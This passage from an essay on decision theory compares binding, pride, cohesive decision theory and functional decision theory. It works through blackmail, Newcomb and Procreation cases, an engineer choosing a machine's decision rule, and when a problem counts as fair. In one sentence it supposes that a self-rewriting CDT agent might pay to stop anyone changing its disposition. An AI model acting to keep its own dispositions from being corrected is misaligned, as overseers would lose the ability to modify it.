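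Binding avoids the question of whether refusing is rational, because a bound agent doesn't choose. Schwarz wrote in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022) that nobody can rationally decide to take one box, but that a rational agent might still end up taking one because it had bound itself before the prediction. Donald could bind himself to refuse Stormy in the same way.

The term comes from a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who defend standard decision theory against cases in which it leads agents to disaster. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, retells one of these cases. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes in two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled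 from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Eve believes that taking one piece has no effect on whether she takes the others. A single piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so each is worth taking. She takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If Eve could bind herself to take only the first hundred pieces, she would stay in Eden and have nearly the whole apple.

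Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne don't blame Eve's decision theory for this, and conclude that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". Meacham generalizes this into what he calls the Binding Principle, on which a bad result that arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves does not count against their decision theory. On this principle, CDT would not be at fault for much of what CDT agents lose to blackmail, since a CDT agent who could bind itself before the blackmailer's forecast would do so.

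Meacham rejects the principle. He argues that giving Eve the power to bind herself creates a different problem with more options, and that a theory's good advice in that problem doesn't excuse its bad advice in the original one. He allows an excuse only where no decision theory could avoid the bad result without binding, and he describes a theory that can avoid it. Under his cohesive decision theory, an agent should find the complete strategy with the highest expected utility, given its initial probabilities and values, and follow it. In effect, the agent does what it would have bound itself to do. This theory doesn't keep CDT's verdicts on acts, because it counts refusing as rational.

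Even if accepted, the principle would not excuse all of CDT's losses. Meacham considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born. The agent can never influence the forecast by binding itself, so a CDT agent takes both boxes and probably gets $1,000.

He also distinguishes two meanings of "binding". An agent might have extra options, each of which takes it straight to the outcome of some plan, or it might have the willpower to carry out whatever it plans. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne need the extra options. Willpower alone wouldn't help an agent that always does what standard decision theory recommends at each step, because it couldn't keep a plan to do anything else. Andreou takes willpower more seriously, and surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute, that is, willing to stick to a plan that conflicts with its present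 preferences. If those arguments are right, devices that penalise or remove the alternatives may be needlessly roundabout.

Donald may not anticipate Stormy's blackmail, so binding himself would help only if he did it without a particular blackmailer in mind. Wolfgang Spohn has similarly proposed that we should all bind ourselves now to one-boxing in case we ever face Newcomb's problem. Schwarz replies with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes are as usual, but the demon puts the million in the opaque box if she thinks you would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem, and leaves that box empty if she thinks you would take one. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge. If she predicts correctly, people who bound themselves to one-boxing in the original problem get $1,000 and committed two-boxers get $1,001,000.

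If both demons are 99% accurate, binding gains $979,000 on average in Newcomb's problem and loses $980,000 in the Revenge. So binding is worthwhile only if Newcomb's problem is at least slightly more likely than the Revenge, and Schwarz says we have no idea which is more likely. A commenter answered that people often decide whether to trust someone by judging their character, which resembles Newcomb's problem, whereas vengeful demons are rare. The commenter seems to be right about blackmail, since a blackmailer has an obvious reason to avoid people who won't pay, and it is much harder to think of a reason to seek them out.

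### FDT as a theory of commitment

Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026) proposes extending pre-emptive binding to every problem of this type. It asks readers to make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. Someone who has made it refuses blackmail, pays the driver and takes the box with the bomb, as an FDT agent would. But they needn't believe that these acts are rational, or that their choices have any bearing on the past. Schmied distinguishes decision theory, which is about which choices are rational, from commitment theory, which is about when to force one's future self to be irrational.

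Schmied prefers this to global CDT for two reasons. It replaces separate verdicts on characters, rules and plans with the single idea of acting as one would have committed to act. It is also meant to cover problems people did not anticipate when forming their character. Suppose a predictor asks you for money because a coin landed tails, and says that on heads she would have paid you much more, provided she predicted that you would pay on tails. If the result was determined all along, heads was never possible. Once you know it was tails, being disposed to pay has no benefit under global CDT, unless you acquired the disposition beforehand. The great commitment requires you to work out what you would have committed to before you knew the result, even if you had never thought about such a case.

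In the comments, Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, objects to conceding the word "rational". He thinks we shouldn't say that we should force our future selves to be irrational until we have ruled out a better account, on which we should simply do what is rational at all times. He also worries that a framing adopted to persuade people will leave them with a muddled concept later. Schmied largely agrees and considers the views common on LessWrong closer to the truth, but offered the framing mainly as an easier place to start a conversation.

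Another commenter asks why someone who actually faces the bomb should go through with it, and can make sense of doing so only if that person might be the predictor's simulation. A third argues that nobody can be certain enough of any decision theory to burn to death for it. Such doubts don't matter if the great commitment really fixes what the person will do, but if it is only a firm resolution, they need a reason to keep it when the bomb is in front of them. Schmied describes a psychological change, a sense of loyalty to one's past self, and compares it with telling yourself at night to get up early. Many people do get up early, but people also break such resolutions quite often, even when much less than their lives is at stake.

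The content of the commitment is also vague. One reader wondered whether they had just committed themselves to demanding $9 whenever they had to split $10 with someone. Schmied leaves such details to further research and says that making the commitment is good by definition. That isn't quite true for a CDT agent, because committing now can influence only forecasts that depend on what the agent is like from now on. For other forecasts, CDT advises against committing. Schmied notes this gap in a footnote but thinks it hardly matters for people, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough. It matters more for a machine if somebody has kept its old code and can base forecasts on it.

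### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein examine what a CDT agent would do if it could rewrite its own decision rule. They begin with an agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the agent can rewrite itself before it is copied, it sees that both players will have whatever rule it adopts, so it rewrites itself to cooperate and gets 2 instead of 1. If it can rewrite itself only after being copied, it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own and still defects. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets 1.

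Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to follow from then on whichever plan its causal calculation ranks best at the time of the change. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the new agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examined the new agent, but takes both if she examined the original CDT agent and inferred from that what its successor would do. Any agents it builds will follow the same rule.

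In this example, a CDT agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, and two blackmailers predict whether it will pay them. Alice uses a copy of Monday's code to work out how the agent will change and how it will then respond to blackmail. Beth studies the rewritten agent on Wednesday. Each is right 95% of the time and sends a demand only if she predicts payment. The agent can tell their demands apart, and it loses 1 if it pays a demand and 9 if it refuses. It also knows that agents with its original code end up paying people like Alice, so it assigns a 95% probability to receiving a demand from her.

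| Rule the agent could adopt on Tuesday | Expected loss to Alice | Expected loss to Beth | Total, as the CDT agent calculates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay both | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| Pay Alice, refuse Beth | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.40 |
| Refuse both | 8.55 | 0.45 | 9.00 |

The agent's new rule will cause Beth's forecast, so refusing her lowers the chance of her demand from 95% to 5%. The new rule can't affect what Alice finds in Monday's code, so the agent still puts the chance of her demand at 95% and expects to lose 0.95 × 9 = 8.55 by refusing. It therefore chooses a rule that pays Alice and refuses Beth. An agent that had followed FDT from the start would refuse both. Alice would have seen from Monday's code that it refuses, and its average loss would be 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. The CDT agent gains from rewriting itself, but it doesn't become an FDT agent, because it still pays Alice.

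Whether the agent pays depends on which version of it the blackmailer studies, not on when she acts. If Alice waited until Friday to read Monday's code, the agent would still pay her. Soares and Fallenstein describe the agent's reasoning in the stolen-code case, where the demand is $100 million and the threatened loss is $150 million. If the instance of the agent that the blackmailer examines commits itself to refusing, no demand will come and the real agent doesn't need to commit. If that instance doesn't commit, the demand will come whatever the real agent does, and paying will be cheaper than refusing. The agent therefore stays disposed to pay, and might even spend up to $49 million to stop anyone from changing that disposition.

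A causal decision theorist can accept all of this. If the real agent can't affect the forecast, committing to refuse would only add to its loss. The result is mainly a problem for someone who hopes to start with a CDT agent and let it correct its own shortcomings, because it will never correct this one. An engineer who builds in the refusal from the start avoids the problem, since no earlier version of the agent would pay.

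### Giving Donald some pride

Schwarz also suggests keeping CDT and changing what the agent cares about so that it refuses blackmail. If Donald is so proud that he would rather bring Stormy down with him than submit, refusing is rational, and CDT recommends it even after she has made the demand. Stormy can foresee his refusal as easily as an FDT agent's, so she has the same reason not to blackmail him.

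Suppose that submitting to a blackmailer hurts Donald's pride by k, in addition to the hush money. With the usual stakes, he loses 1 + k if he pays and 9 if he refuses, so he refuses if k is more than 8. If k is 10, for example, he would lose 11 by paying, so he refuses. If Stormy is right 95% of the time, he receives a demand 5% of the time and loses 0.45 on average, the same as any other refuser. He doesn't need willpower or an earlier commitment, because refusing is what he most wants to do when he receives the demand.

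The pride has to be very strong when exposure would be ruinous. In Mechanical Blackmail, the victim must value not submitting at more than $999,000. In Schwarz's example, if ruin costs $100,000, Donald must value defying a demand for $1 at more than $99,999. Few people are that proud.

It is also hard to give an agent the right amount of pride. Against a blackmailer who is right 95% of the time, refusing is the better rule as long as exposure is less than 19 times as bad as losing the hush money. For Donald's pride to match this rule, the blow to his pride from submitting must be 18 times as bad as losing the money. If the blackmailer is right only 80% of the time, it must be 3 times as bad. Suppose Donald's pride is fixed at 10, the hush money is 1, and exposure is a loss of 9. He still refuses the 80% accurate blackmailer and loses 1.8 on average, while an agent who pays loses 0.8. An FDT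 agent that learned how accurate the blackmailer was would switch to paying.

Pride does the most harm when the blackmailer hasn't made any prediction. Suppose that 20% of blackmailers threaten everyone and the rest predict perfectly. A payer always receives a demand and loses 1. The proud Donald receives only the indiscriminate demands, but he refuses them and loses 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 on average. An FDT agent that can recognise an indiscriminate demand pays it and loses only 0.2 on average. An engineer could try to give Donald a subtler pride, so that he resents being singled out as someone who would pay but doesn't mind an indiscriminate demand. But to choose the right kind of pride, she would first have to work out which demands it is best to refuse, which is the calculation FDT requires of the agent.

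### Caring about a twin

Schwarz treats cooperation the same way, using the twin prisoner's dilemma. The police have arrested Twinky and her clone. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Neither cares what happens to the other.

If Twinky follows CDT, she confesses, because confessing saves her one year if her clone stays silent and five years if her clone confesses. Her clone does the same, and both get five years. If she follows FDT, she treats the two choices as outputs of one function, so she compares one year each with five years each and stays silent. This reasoning can work even if the clone isn't a perfect copy. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, cooperating against a player who makes the same choice 90% of the time is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and defecting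 is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

Schwarz's alternative is a Twinky who cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, so she tries to minimise the total years the two of them serve.

| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 2 years | 10 years |
| Twinky confesses | 10 years | 10 years |

Schwarz says that staying silent is now the dominant option. With these prison sentences it is only weakly dominant, because if her clone confesses, Twinky's choice doesn't change the total years served. If she cares even slightly less about her clone than about herself, she does better to confess when she expects her clone to confess. For example, if she gives her clone's years half the weight of her own, CDT recommends silence only if she thinks her clone is more than about 42% likely to stay silent. Two such agents might both stay silent or both confess,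 depending on what they expect of each other. An FDT agent doesn't need to predict the other's choice separately, because it supposes that both will choose the same way.

Concern for others can also be exploited. A selfish stranger will confess even if Twinky cares about him as much as she cares about herself. She is then indifferent between staying silent and confessing, and if she stays silent, she gets ten years and he goes free. A selfish FDT agent stays silent with its clone but confesses if the other prisoner's choice doesn't depend on its decision function.

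More concern for others isn't always better, either. Andreou describes a case from Peter Vanderschraaf in which some shipwrecked people have one biscuit left. They are perfectly selfless, so each prefers to leave it for the others. If they all do, they starve. Their concern for one another puts them in a prisoner's dilemma. The right amount of concern therefore depends on the game, just as the right amount of pride depends on the blackmailer.

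### Goals and strategies

One objection is that this approach confuses goals with strategies. The engineer wanted Donald to keep his money and reputation, and refusing was a way to do that, but she built someone who wants to refuse. This new goal will also affect him in situations she didn't consider. He may turn down a reasonable legal settlement because it feels like blackmail, and he will keep refusing even after blackmailers stop trying to predict their victims. An FDT agent keeps its original goals and refuses only when refusing serves them.

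Changing Donald's values also changes the question, because FDT is meant to be a theory of what he should do given what he already cares about, and a proud Donald cares about something else. Schwarz says only that if he wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. That agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which Schwarz thinks practically never arises. He doesn't claim to have shown that CDT serves the selfish Donald just as well.

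The objection is weaker when applied to people, because nobody gave them pride or kindness to help them win games. Schwarz suggests that the case for FDT may depend on treating utility as only money or years in prison, when real people also care about integrity, morality and punishing unfair offers. If Donald already has enough pride, he should refuse under both CDT and FDT.

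## Whether FDT is the rule an engineer would choose

An engineer who wants a machine that refuses blackmail may still not want to install FDT. She chooses the rule for one machine and counts whatever that choice will cause. An FDT agent considers what would follow if its decision function gave a different output wherever anyone computes or predicts it, and this includes other agents who use the same function and forecasts made before the agent existed. Schwarz points out this difference after granting that the engineer's question is a sensible one. (He adds that she would be wise to avoid FDT in a world where someone punishes its users.)

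The two calculations agree if everyone who runs or forecasts the function responds to this particular machine after it is installed, as when a blackmailer studies the finished machine. They can disagree if someone responds to the function but not to the machine.

In May 2020, a reader of Schwarz's blog suggested a small example, which Schwarz then tidied up. On Monday a dog owner gives Fred $20 for walking her dog. On Friday she asks for $9 back, but she can't make him pay. She convinces him that before paying him she had read the FDT paper, worked out that FDT would have him return the $9, and was so amused that she gave him $20 instead of $10. An FDT agent in Fred's place returns the money, because he ends up with $11 if FDT says to return it and $10 if FDT says to keep it.

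Whether an engineer would want Fred to do this depends on what the owner was responding to. If she was predicting Fred's own behavior, she would have paid him only $10 if he were going to keep the money, so returning it earns him $1 more. But the reader did not assume she knew which theory Fred follows. If she pays $20 because of what the paper recommends, a Fred who follows CDT also gets $20 and keeps all of it. Following FDT then costs Fred $9, because the engineer can change Fred's rule but not what FDT recommends.

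### Procreation

Schwarz's own example, Procreation, has higher stakes. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make his life miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would much rather live miserably than never have existed. If FDT recommended against having children, there would be a significant chance that he didn't exist, so under FDT he should have them. A man in the same position who followed CDT would not have children, and his life would be much better.

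Suppose that never existing is worth 0 to the son, a miserable life 6 and a happy life 10. There is a 50% chance that his father faced the same choice, and if his father didn't, the son would have been born anyway. An FDT agent values the output "have children" at 6 and the output "have none" at 0.5 × 10 = 5, so he has children. But the son exists whatever rule an engineer gives him, so she would compare 6 with 10 and choose a rule under which he has no children.

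Defenders of FDT have replied that the story makes no sense. If the father faced the same choice, he must have had children because of his own father, and so on back through the generations. A commenter argued in 2019 that such a line can have no beginning, so no FDT agent could face the problem and no designer needs to prepare for it. James, the reader who disputed the $1 blackmail case, made a related objection in 2022. James argued that the father's existence didn't depend on the choice in the way the son's does, so the father would have had no children, unless his decision differed in some way that also breaks the link with the son's.

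Schwarz answered that his cases involve uncertainty, and that the son only has *reason to believe* that his father faced the same choice. He said that CDT and EDT can both handle the case without paradox, and he was willing to be corrected about FDT if someone would apply it properly. His wording seems to avoid the regress. FDT's function takes the agent's beliefs as input, so the family line could begin with a man who wrongly believed that his father had faced the choice and followed FDT. That man would have children for the same reason as everyone after him, and his descendants' beliefs about their fathers would be true.

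Another commenter objected that the comparison gives CDT an easier problem, because the payoffs change with the theory. A CDT agent who has no children gets a happy life, while an FDT agent who has none may never be born. In a variant meant to be fairer, the father follows the same theory as his son. With the numbers above, the sons' expected payoffs are:

| Son's theory | Father follows FDT | Father follows the son's theory |
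|---|---|---|
| FDT (has children) | 6 | 6 |
| CDT (has none) | 10 | 5 |

CDT does worse in the variant because a CDT father who faced the choice would have had no children. The variant is a good test for someone choosing a rule for the whole family before the father decides. A manufacturer is in a similar position when it chooses the rule for an entire product line before selling the first machine. An engineer replacing the rule in one machine, with hundreds of others already running, is in the position of the agent in Schwarz's original case, but FDT gives the engineer the same answer as the manufacturer.

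### Supposing that a function returns something else

James compared thought experiments in decision theory to unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on their code. He proposed writing the theory as a program that takes a problem and returns a strategy, writing the problem as a program that scores strategies, and checking whether the theory gets the highest score. He claimed that FDT passes every such test. Schwarz replied that someone has to decide what counts as passing, and that FDT, unlike CDT and EDT, is still only a sketch. An engineer would run into this problem as soon as she tried to write the program for FDT.

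To evaluate an output that the machine's function doesn't return, the program needs a counterpossible, a conditional that supposes something impossible. Mathematicians also make impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction, but in those proofs anything follows from a contradiction. Schwarz observes that, by that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the second box would be empty, contain a million, and contain a round square. MacAskill also finds it hard to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so such a world might have no atoms, and therefore no predictor or boxes.

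Schwarz also asks what would stay the same if Donald's function refused Stormy's demand. If the function would also refuse to pay the driver who rescues people from the desert, then refusing Stormy looks disastrous for a reason unrelated to her. FDT would then be recommending that Donald give in to Stormy because of the advantages of paying the driver in a different problem.

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argues that most agents don't need to suppose anything impossible. A particular function could not have returned a different output, but an agent could have used a different function. In the same way, there could have been nine planets, even though the number eight could not have been nine. Few people know which function describes how they decide, so they can suppose "my decision procedure returns 'refuse'" by imagining that they have a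 different procedure. Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks this reading gives FDT's defenders the verdicts they want in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem.

It may not give them the same verdict in Procreation. A son can imagine having a different procedure while his father still had the old one, and then he has no reason to have children. This would bring FDT closer to the engineer's calculation, but FDT would no longer count the function everywhere.

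An agent must again suppose something impossible if it is certain which function it uses and would remain certain whatever the function returned. A machine that can read its own source code might be like this, and Kocurek notes that the original motivation for FDT was to guide artificial agents. Schwarz had argued that such a machine's probabilities would be incoherent, since it would remain certain of elementary arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out. Kocurek replies that this confuses two uses of logical words. The machine may use "not" in an unusual way within its supposition, while the theorist describing the machine uses it in the ordinary way. The machine can then be certain of something it would express as "A and not A" while its probabilities still obey the standard axioms as the theorist states them.

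On this approach, the machine reinterprets its own terms so that the impossible statement is true, and then checks what else is true under that interpretation. This doesn't settle which interpretations are reasonable, which Kocurek says depends on context. One suggestion is to let artificial agents learn which dependencies bring them the most utility in typical scenarios. But an engineer who trained a machine this way would have to decide which scenarios are typical and how to score it in them, so she would be doing the lifetime calculation herself and the machine would be learning its results.

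### When two processes run the same function

An FDT machine also has to identify which other processes compute its function. MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one whose displays match, except that the foreign one shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means "negative" in both countries, the foreign calculator works out a sum and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. If people abroad use the sign to mark positive numbers, the calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and no further fact about whether they run the same algorithm.

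The same doubt applies to a predictor's simulation, since one could interpret its output in more than one way. FDT might then recommend taking one box under one interpretation and two boxes under another. If interpretations are too generous, a process in the US economy could count as running the agent's algorithm just because it happens to have the same structure. Supposing a different output would then mean supposing a different economy, and that change could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

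The engineer can largely ignore this puzzle when she calculates a lifetime score. She needs to know how often blackmailers threaten machines that use each rule, which she could estimate by showing several machines to a blackmailer's program and recording which ones it selects. But if she installs FDT, the machine has to decide whether the program runs the machine's own function. Suppose paying loses 1, refusing loses 9, and the blackmailer is right 95% of the time. The machine refuses if it counts the blackmailer's program as a copy of its function, and pays if it regards the blackmailer's accuracy as a mere correlation. The engineer would have to give it a criterion for deciding, because FDT doesn't supply one.

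Many predictors don't run anything like the agent's decision function. MacAskill suggests that Scots might tend to take one box and the English two, so a predictor who knew only people's nationality could do better than chance. Another predictor might look at a person's past choices, or paint one of the boxes that person's favourite colour and expect them to take it. On the most natural reading, FDT treats such forecasts as correlations and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill concludes that FDT recommends two-boxing in the vast majority of possible Newcomb problems, even though the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason to adopt FDT.

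FDT's answer in the nationality case shouldn't trouble an engineer, because installing a one-boxing rule wouldn't change the prediction, just as it wouldn't change a forecast based on age and schooling.

Cases between a mere correlation and a simulation are harder. Suppose a gene-like process, S, makes people likely to take one box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that someone inspects S and puts the money in the box if S will lead the person to take one box. Since an agent is now making predictions, MacAskill presumes that FDT's defenders would recommend taking one box. He then asks what happens if this agent barely understands what it is doing, or if S gradually becomes more complicated and more like an agent. At some point, a tiny physical change would have to switch FDT's advice.

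The engineer's advice would also switch at some point. She prefers one-boxing once installing it raises the chance of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points, but the two rules have the same expected payoff at that threshold, so little is at stake when she switches. By contrast, if an FDT agent must classify S as either computing the agent's decision function or not, and S is 99% accurate, a tiny change in S could move the agent's estimate of the advantage of one-boxing from −$1,000 to $979,000. A theory with degrees of dependence might avoid this jump, but it would need a way to measure them.

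Demski replied to MacAskill that the vagueness was partly deliberate. He said FDT was meant as an umbrella term for a family of theories, to illustrate their main points without too many commitments, and that UDT is more concrete. He also thinks the problems behind the indeterminacy affect other theories. EDT, for example, runs into serious trouble when the agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions. This is a fair defence of FDT as a research programme, but an engineer needs a specific theory to implement.

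### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

Schwarz suggests a simple repair, in which the agent could evaluate an act by supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act in this problem". This supposition is possible, since some agents do choose that act. Those agents may not follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that should matter.

When the agent supposes this, it should imagine having a disposition installed and count only what the installation would change. If it instead counted being a smoker as evidence of the lesion, it would give up smoking for no benefit, as an EDT agent does.

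The repaired theory would be close to the one Justin Fisher presents in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* as an improvement on Gauthier's. Fisher thinks the usual appeals to intuition give no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. He defends his theory by arguing that it better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality.

Fisher assesses dispositions from what he calls the critical point, roughly the last time before the choice when the agent's dispositions would naturally have taken shape. In Newcomb's problem, this comes before the predictor examines the agent, so the theory recommends taking one box. For a machine, the obvious critical point is its installation, so the best disposition is the one with the highest lifetime score. A machine with that disposition refuses a blackmailer who studies it after installation and predicts it accurately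 enough. In Procreation, the son's disposition has no effect on his father, so the son has no children. Fred returns the $9 if the dog owner was predicting what he would do, and keeps it if she was only responding to the paper.

Defenders of FDT have objected that the critical point may come too late. If a predictor made her forecast from the state of the universe before the agent was born, none of the agent's dispositions could influence it, and Fisher's theory would recommend taking both boxes. One could move the critical point back, but Fisher gives only informal guidance on where to put it. An FDT agent doesn't need a critical point and takes one box however early the forecast was.

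That advantage doesn't matter to an engineer who follows CDT, because she can't influence forecasts made before she started work either. The advantage also comes from the same feature of FDT that makes the son miserable in Procreation, where he treats an event from before his birth as depending on his choice.

### Pragmatic FDT

In July 2026 a decision theorist sympathetic to FDT proposed a version called pragmatic FDT, which uses neither counterpossibles nor a general account of when two algorithms are the same. The agent decides in four steps.

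1. It works out which act CDT recommends and that act's expected utility. This is the baseline.
2. It searches the world for processes that probably match its own way of deciding.
3. For each candidate, it finds the best plan on the assumption that the matching process will follow the same plan. It weights the result by the probability that the match is real, and assumes that otherwise the world behaves as CDT expects.
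4. It adopts the best plan that beats the baseline. If none does, it follows CDT.

Two processes match if relabeling the inputs and outputs of the first gives those of the second. MacAskill's calculators match because adding or removing a minus sign turns either display into the other. A match can also be partial. For example, two negotiators might respond the same way to a low offer but differ in everything else.

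To find matches, the agent uses the methods people already use to compare programs. It can look for identical code, test both processes on many inputs, and search for an input on which they differ. If someone claims to be a good predictor, it can check her record with randomised trials to find out whether she is tracking decisions or something like a gene. The agent must also see how to benefit from the match, which rules out the US economy unless somebody can explain how to exploit the resemblance.

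The agent takes one box if the predictor simulates it, and two if the predictor relies on nationality or a gene. MacAskill's sudden switch still occurs, but under the proposal it marks the point at which a usable match appears. The choice can also switch back to two boxes, since an agent clever enough to detect that it was in a simulation would take one box there and both boxes in reality.

Pragmatic FDT's recommendation about blackmail is less clear. Suppose the losses are again 1 for paying and 9 for refusing, the blackmailer's forecasts are right 95% of the time, and a demand has arrived. CDT recommends paying, so the baseline is a loss of 1. The search finds a likely match in the blackmailer's model of the agent. But the four steps don't specify whether the agent should calculate expected utility from before the forecast or after the demand.

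If the agent calculates from after the demand, it loses 9 by refusing however good the match is, so it pays. If it calculates from before the forecast, a refuser loses 0.45 on average when the match is real, and 9 when it isn't, because the demand then comes regardless. Refusing is then better than paying if the agent is more than about 94% sure that the match is real. The starting point also determines the choice in Procreation, where the son has children only if he calculates from the earlier point.

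Since the agent chooses a plan for all its possible inputs, the earlier starting point seems the more natural reading, and on that reading the agent refuses. However, according to the proposal, when others try to extort the agent by reasoning about predictions, it ignores the match and goes back to CDT. Taken literally, this means it pays. A blackmailer who is right 95% of the time would foresee this, and the agent would lose 0.95 on average, while a refuser would lose 0.45.

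The exception may have been meant to cover only threats designed to exploit the agent's habit of looking for matches, because the same proposal compares Bomb to a ransomware attack and defends the company's refusal to pay as something a winning policy requires. As written, though, the exception gives up the benefit that attracted the engineer to FDT. She would have to narrow it or leave it out.

### Rules of thumb

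In November 2022, a commenter on Schwarz's blog described an engineering problem in which both CDT and FDT seem to do badly. An aircraft has three identical autopilots, and a circuit follows whatever command at least two of them give. This protects the aircraft if a cosmic ray corrupts one autopilot. If all three disagree, the aircraft should divert to the nearest airport, because flying on with one working autopilot is too risky.

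An autopilot that follows CDT expects the other two autopilots to agree and outvote it, so all its commands look equally good. Its command matters only if the others have failed, and in that case it should divert. The commenter argued that three such autopilots might therefore never reach the destination. FDT autopilots would treat their three commands as one output, which seems right. But the commenter worried that supposing a different output would also mean supposing different commands at all similar moments in the past. The commenter feared that this would contradict the instruments and that the aircraft would crash.

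Schwarz disagreed about the crash, because one can consider what would follow from a supposition one knows to be false. He found a version with three human pilots perplexing for CDT, and said it seems to be a Newcomb-type problem that is relatively easy to set up. He suggested that each autopilot decide as if the others weren't there, and that the aircraft divert if they disagree. The commenter accepted that something like this would work, with an extra rule for the decision to divert, because the safety of flying on depends on how many autopilots are working.

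Schwarz's solution gives each autopilot a false picture of its situation because the system works better that way. MacAskill makes a similar point about decision procedures in general. He says he is very glad that he doesn't run CDT, EDT or FDT, because his brain couldn't handle the calculations. He nearly always follows rough rules that take much less computation. Even when he calculates an expected value, he leaves out most possible acts and states of the world, since including them all would take years. He expects the best procedure for an AI to be much messier than any of the three theories, and to depend on the AI's computing resources and environment.

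An engineer can allow for limited computation by deducting points for deliberation from the lifetime score. Suppose that 90% of blackmailers are right 95% of the time and the rest are right 80% of the time, with the usual losses of 1 and 9. A machine that never pays loses 0.585 on average. A machine that works out each blackmailer's accuracy, then refuses the better predictors and pays the others, loses 0.485 before any deduction. If the deduction averages more than 0.1, the machine that never pays does better.

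A simple rule may also be easier to predict, which helps a machine that refuses blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer is right 95% of the time about a machine that never pays, but only 85% of the time about one that first has to judge whether her model matches its own reasoning. Refusing is worthwhile only if she is right more than 90% of the time, so the more sophisticated machine would correctly decide to pay her. It would lose 0.85 on average, while the simple one would lose 0.45.

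## Which decision problems are a fair test

For any decision rule, one can describe a world where agents do badly because they use it. An engineer who expects somebody to fine machines that run FDT has a good reason to install a different rule, and the same is true for CDT and EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can outperform all others in every setting. Anyone who claims that FDT agents earn more than agents using rival theories therefore has to say which problems count as a fair test.

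Some proponents of functional decision theory (FDT) compare decision theories on what they informally call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They think FDT does better than causal and evidential decision theory across such problems, and say they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair one in which it loses to a rival. But they admit that they can't define fairness exactly.

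"How the agent behaves" has to include what the agent would do in situations that may never arise. For instance, if Donald would refuse blackmail, he usually benefits without ever having to refuse. The draft that Schwarz refereed mentioned the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior". If only actual behavior counted, two of the best examples for FDT, blackmail and the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, would not be fair.

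One more exact definition of a fair problem requires that any two agents who would act the same way in it have the same expected payoff. This rules out problems that fine agents for using FDT, since two agents could act identically and only one would pay. It allows Newcomb's problem, as long as the predictor is equally accurate about everyone.

### Punishing a theory or a disposition

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a predictor would be unfair if she scanned an agent's brain, found that it followed CDT, and left box B empty for that reason. Newcomb's predictor leaves it empty because she expects the agent to take both boxes. Since CDT agents do take both boxes, the two predictors could leave box B empty for the same agents. One could tell them apart with a CDT agent that had bound itself to take only box B, because only Newcomb's predictor would fill the box for it.

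*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), the post that proposed pragmatic FDT, makes a similar point about a predictor who uses nationality to make her predictions. Suppose Scots take one box because they use something like FDT, and the predictor fills the box for anyone she identifies as using it. According to the post, a Scot who understands this should take both boxes, because the predictor responds to who the Scot is rather than to what the Scot will do.

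An engineer can often get around someone who punishes machines for running a particular theory. In the earlier example, where the blackmailer is right 95% of the time, refusing saves 0.5 on average. If machines running FDT also face an average fine of 1, installing FDT is worse than installing a rule that pays the blackmailer. But a machine with a simple instruction never to pay would save the 0.5 and avoid the fine. This doesn't work against someone who punishes every machine that would refuse blackmail, whatever makes it refuse.

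The hardest cases to classify are those where the payoff depends on what the agent would do in some other problem. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 only to people she expects to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and a game that punishes anyone who would take the $100 in the cosmic ray problem, as CDT agents would. They don't regard either case as evidence against the theory whose agents lose.

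Yudkowsky's short encyclopedia entry *Fair problem class* (January 2017) uses a looser definition, under which payoffs may depend on agents' "choices and policies" but not directly on their algorithms. A policy could include what the agent would do in other problems, so the mind-reader problem might count as fair under this definition.

| What the payoff depends on | Example | Fair if only behavior in the problem counts? | Fair if policies count? |
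|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's theory | A fine for using FDT | No | No |
| What the agent would do in this problem | Newcomb's problem | Yes | Yes |
| What the agent would do in another problem | The mind reader | No | Apparently yes |

### A problem for every theory

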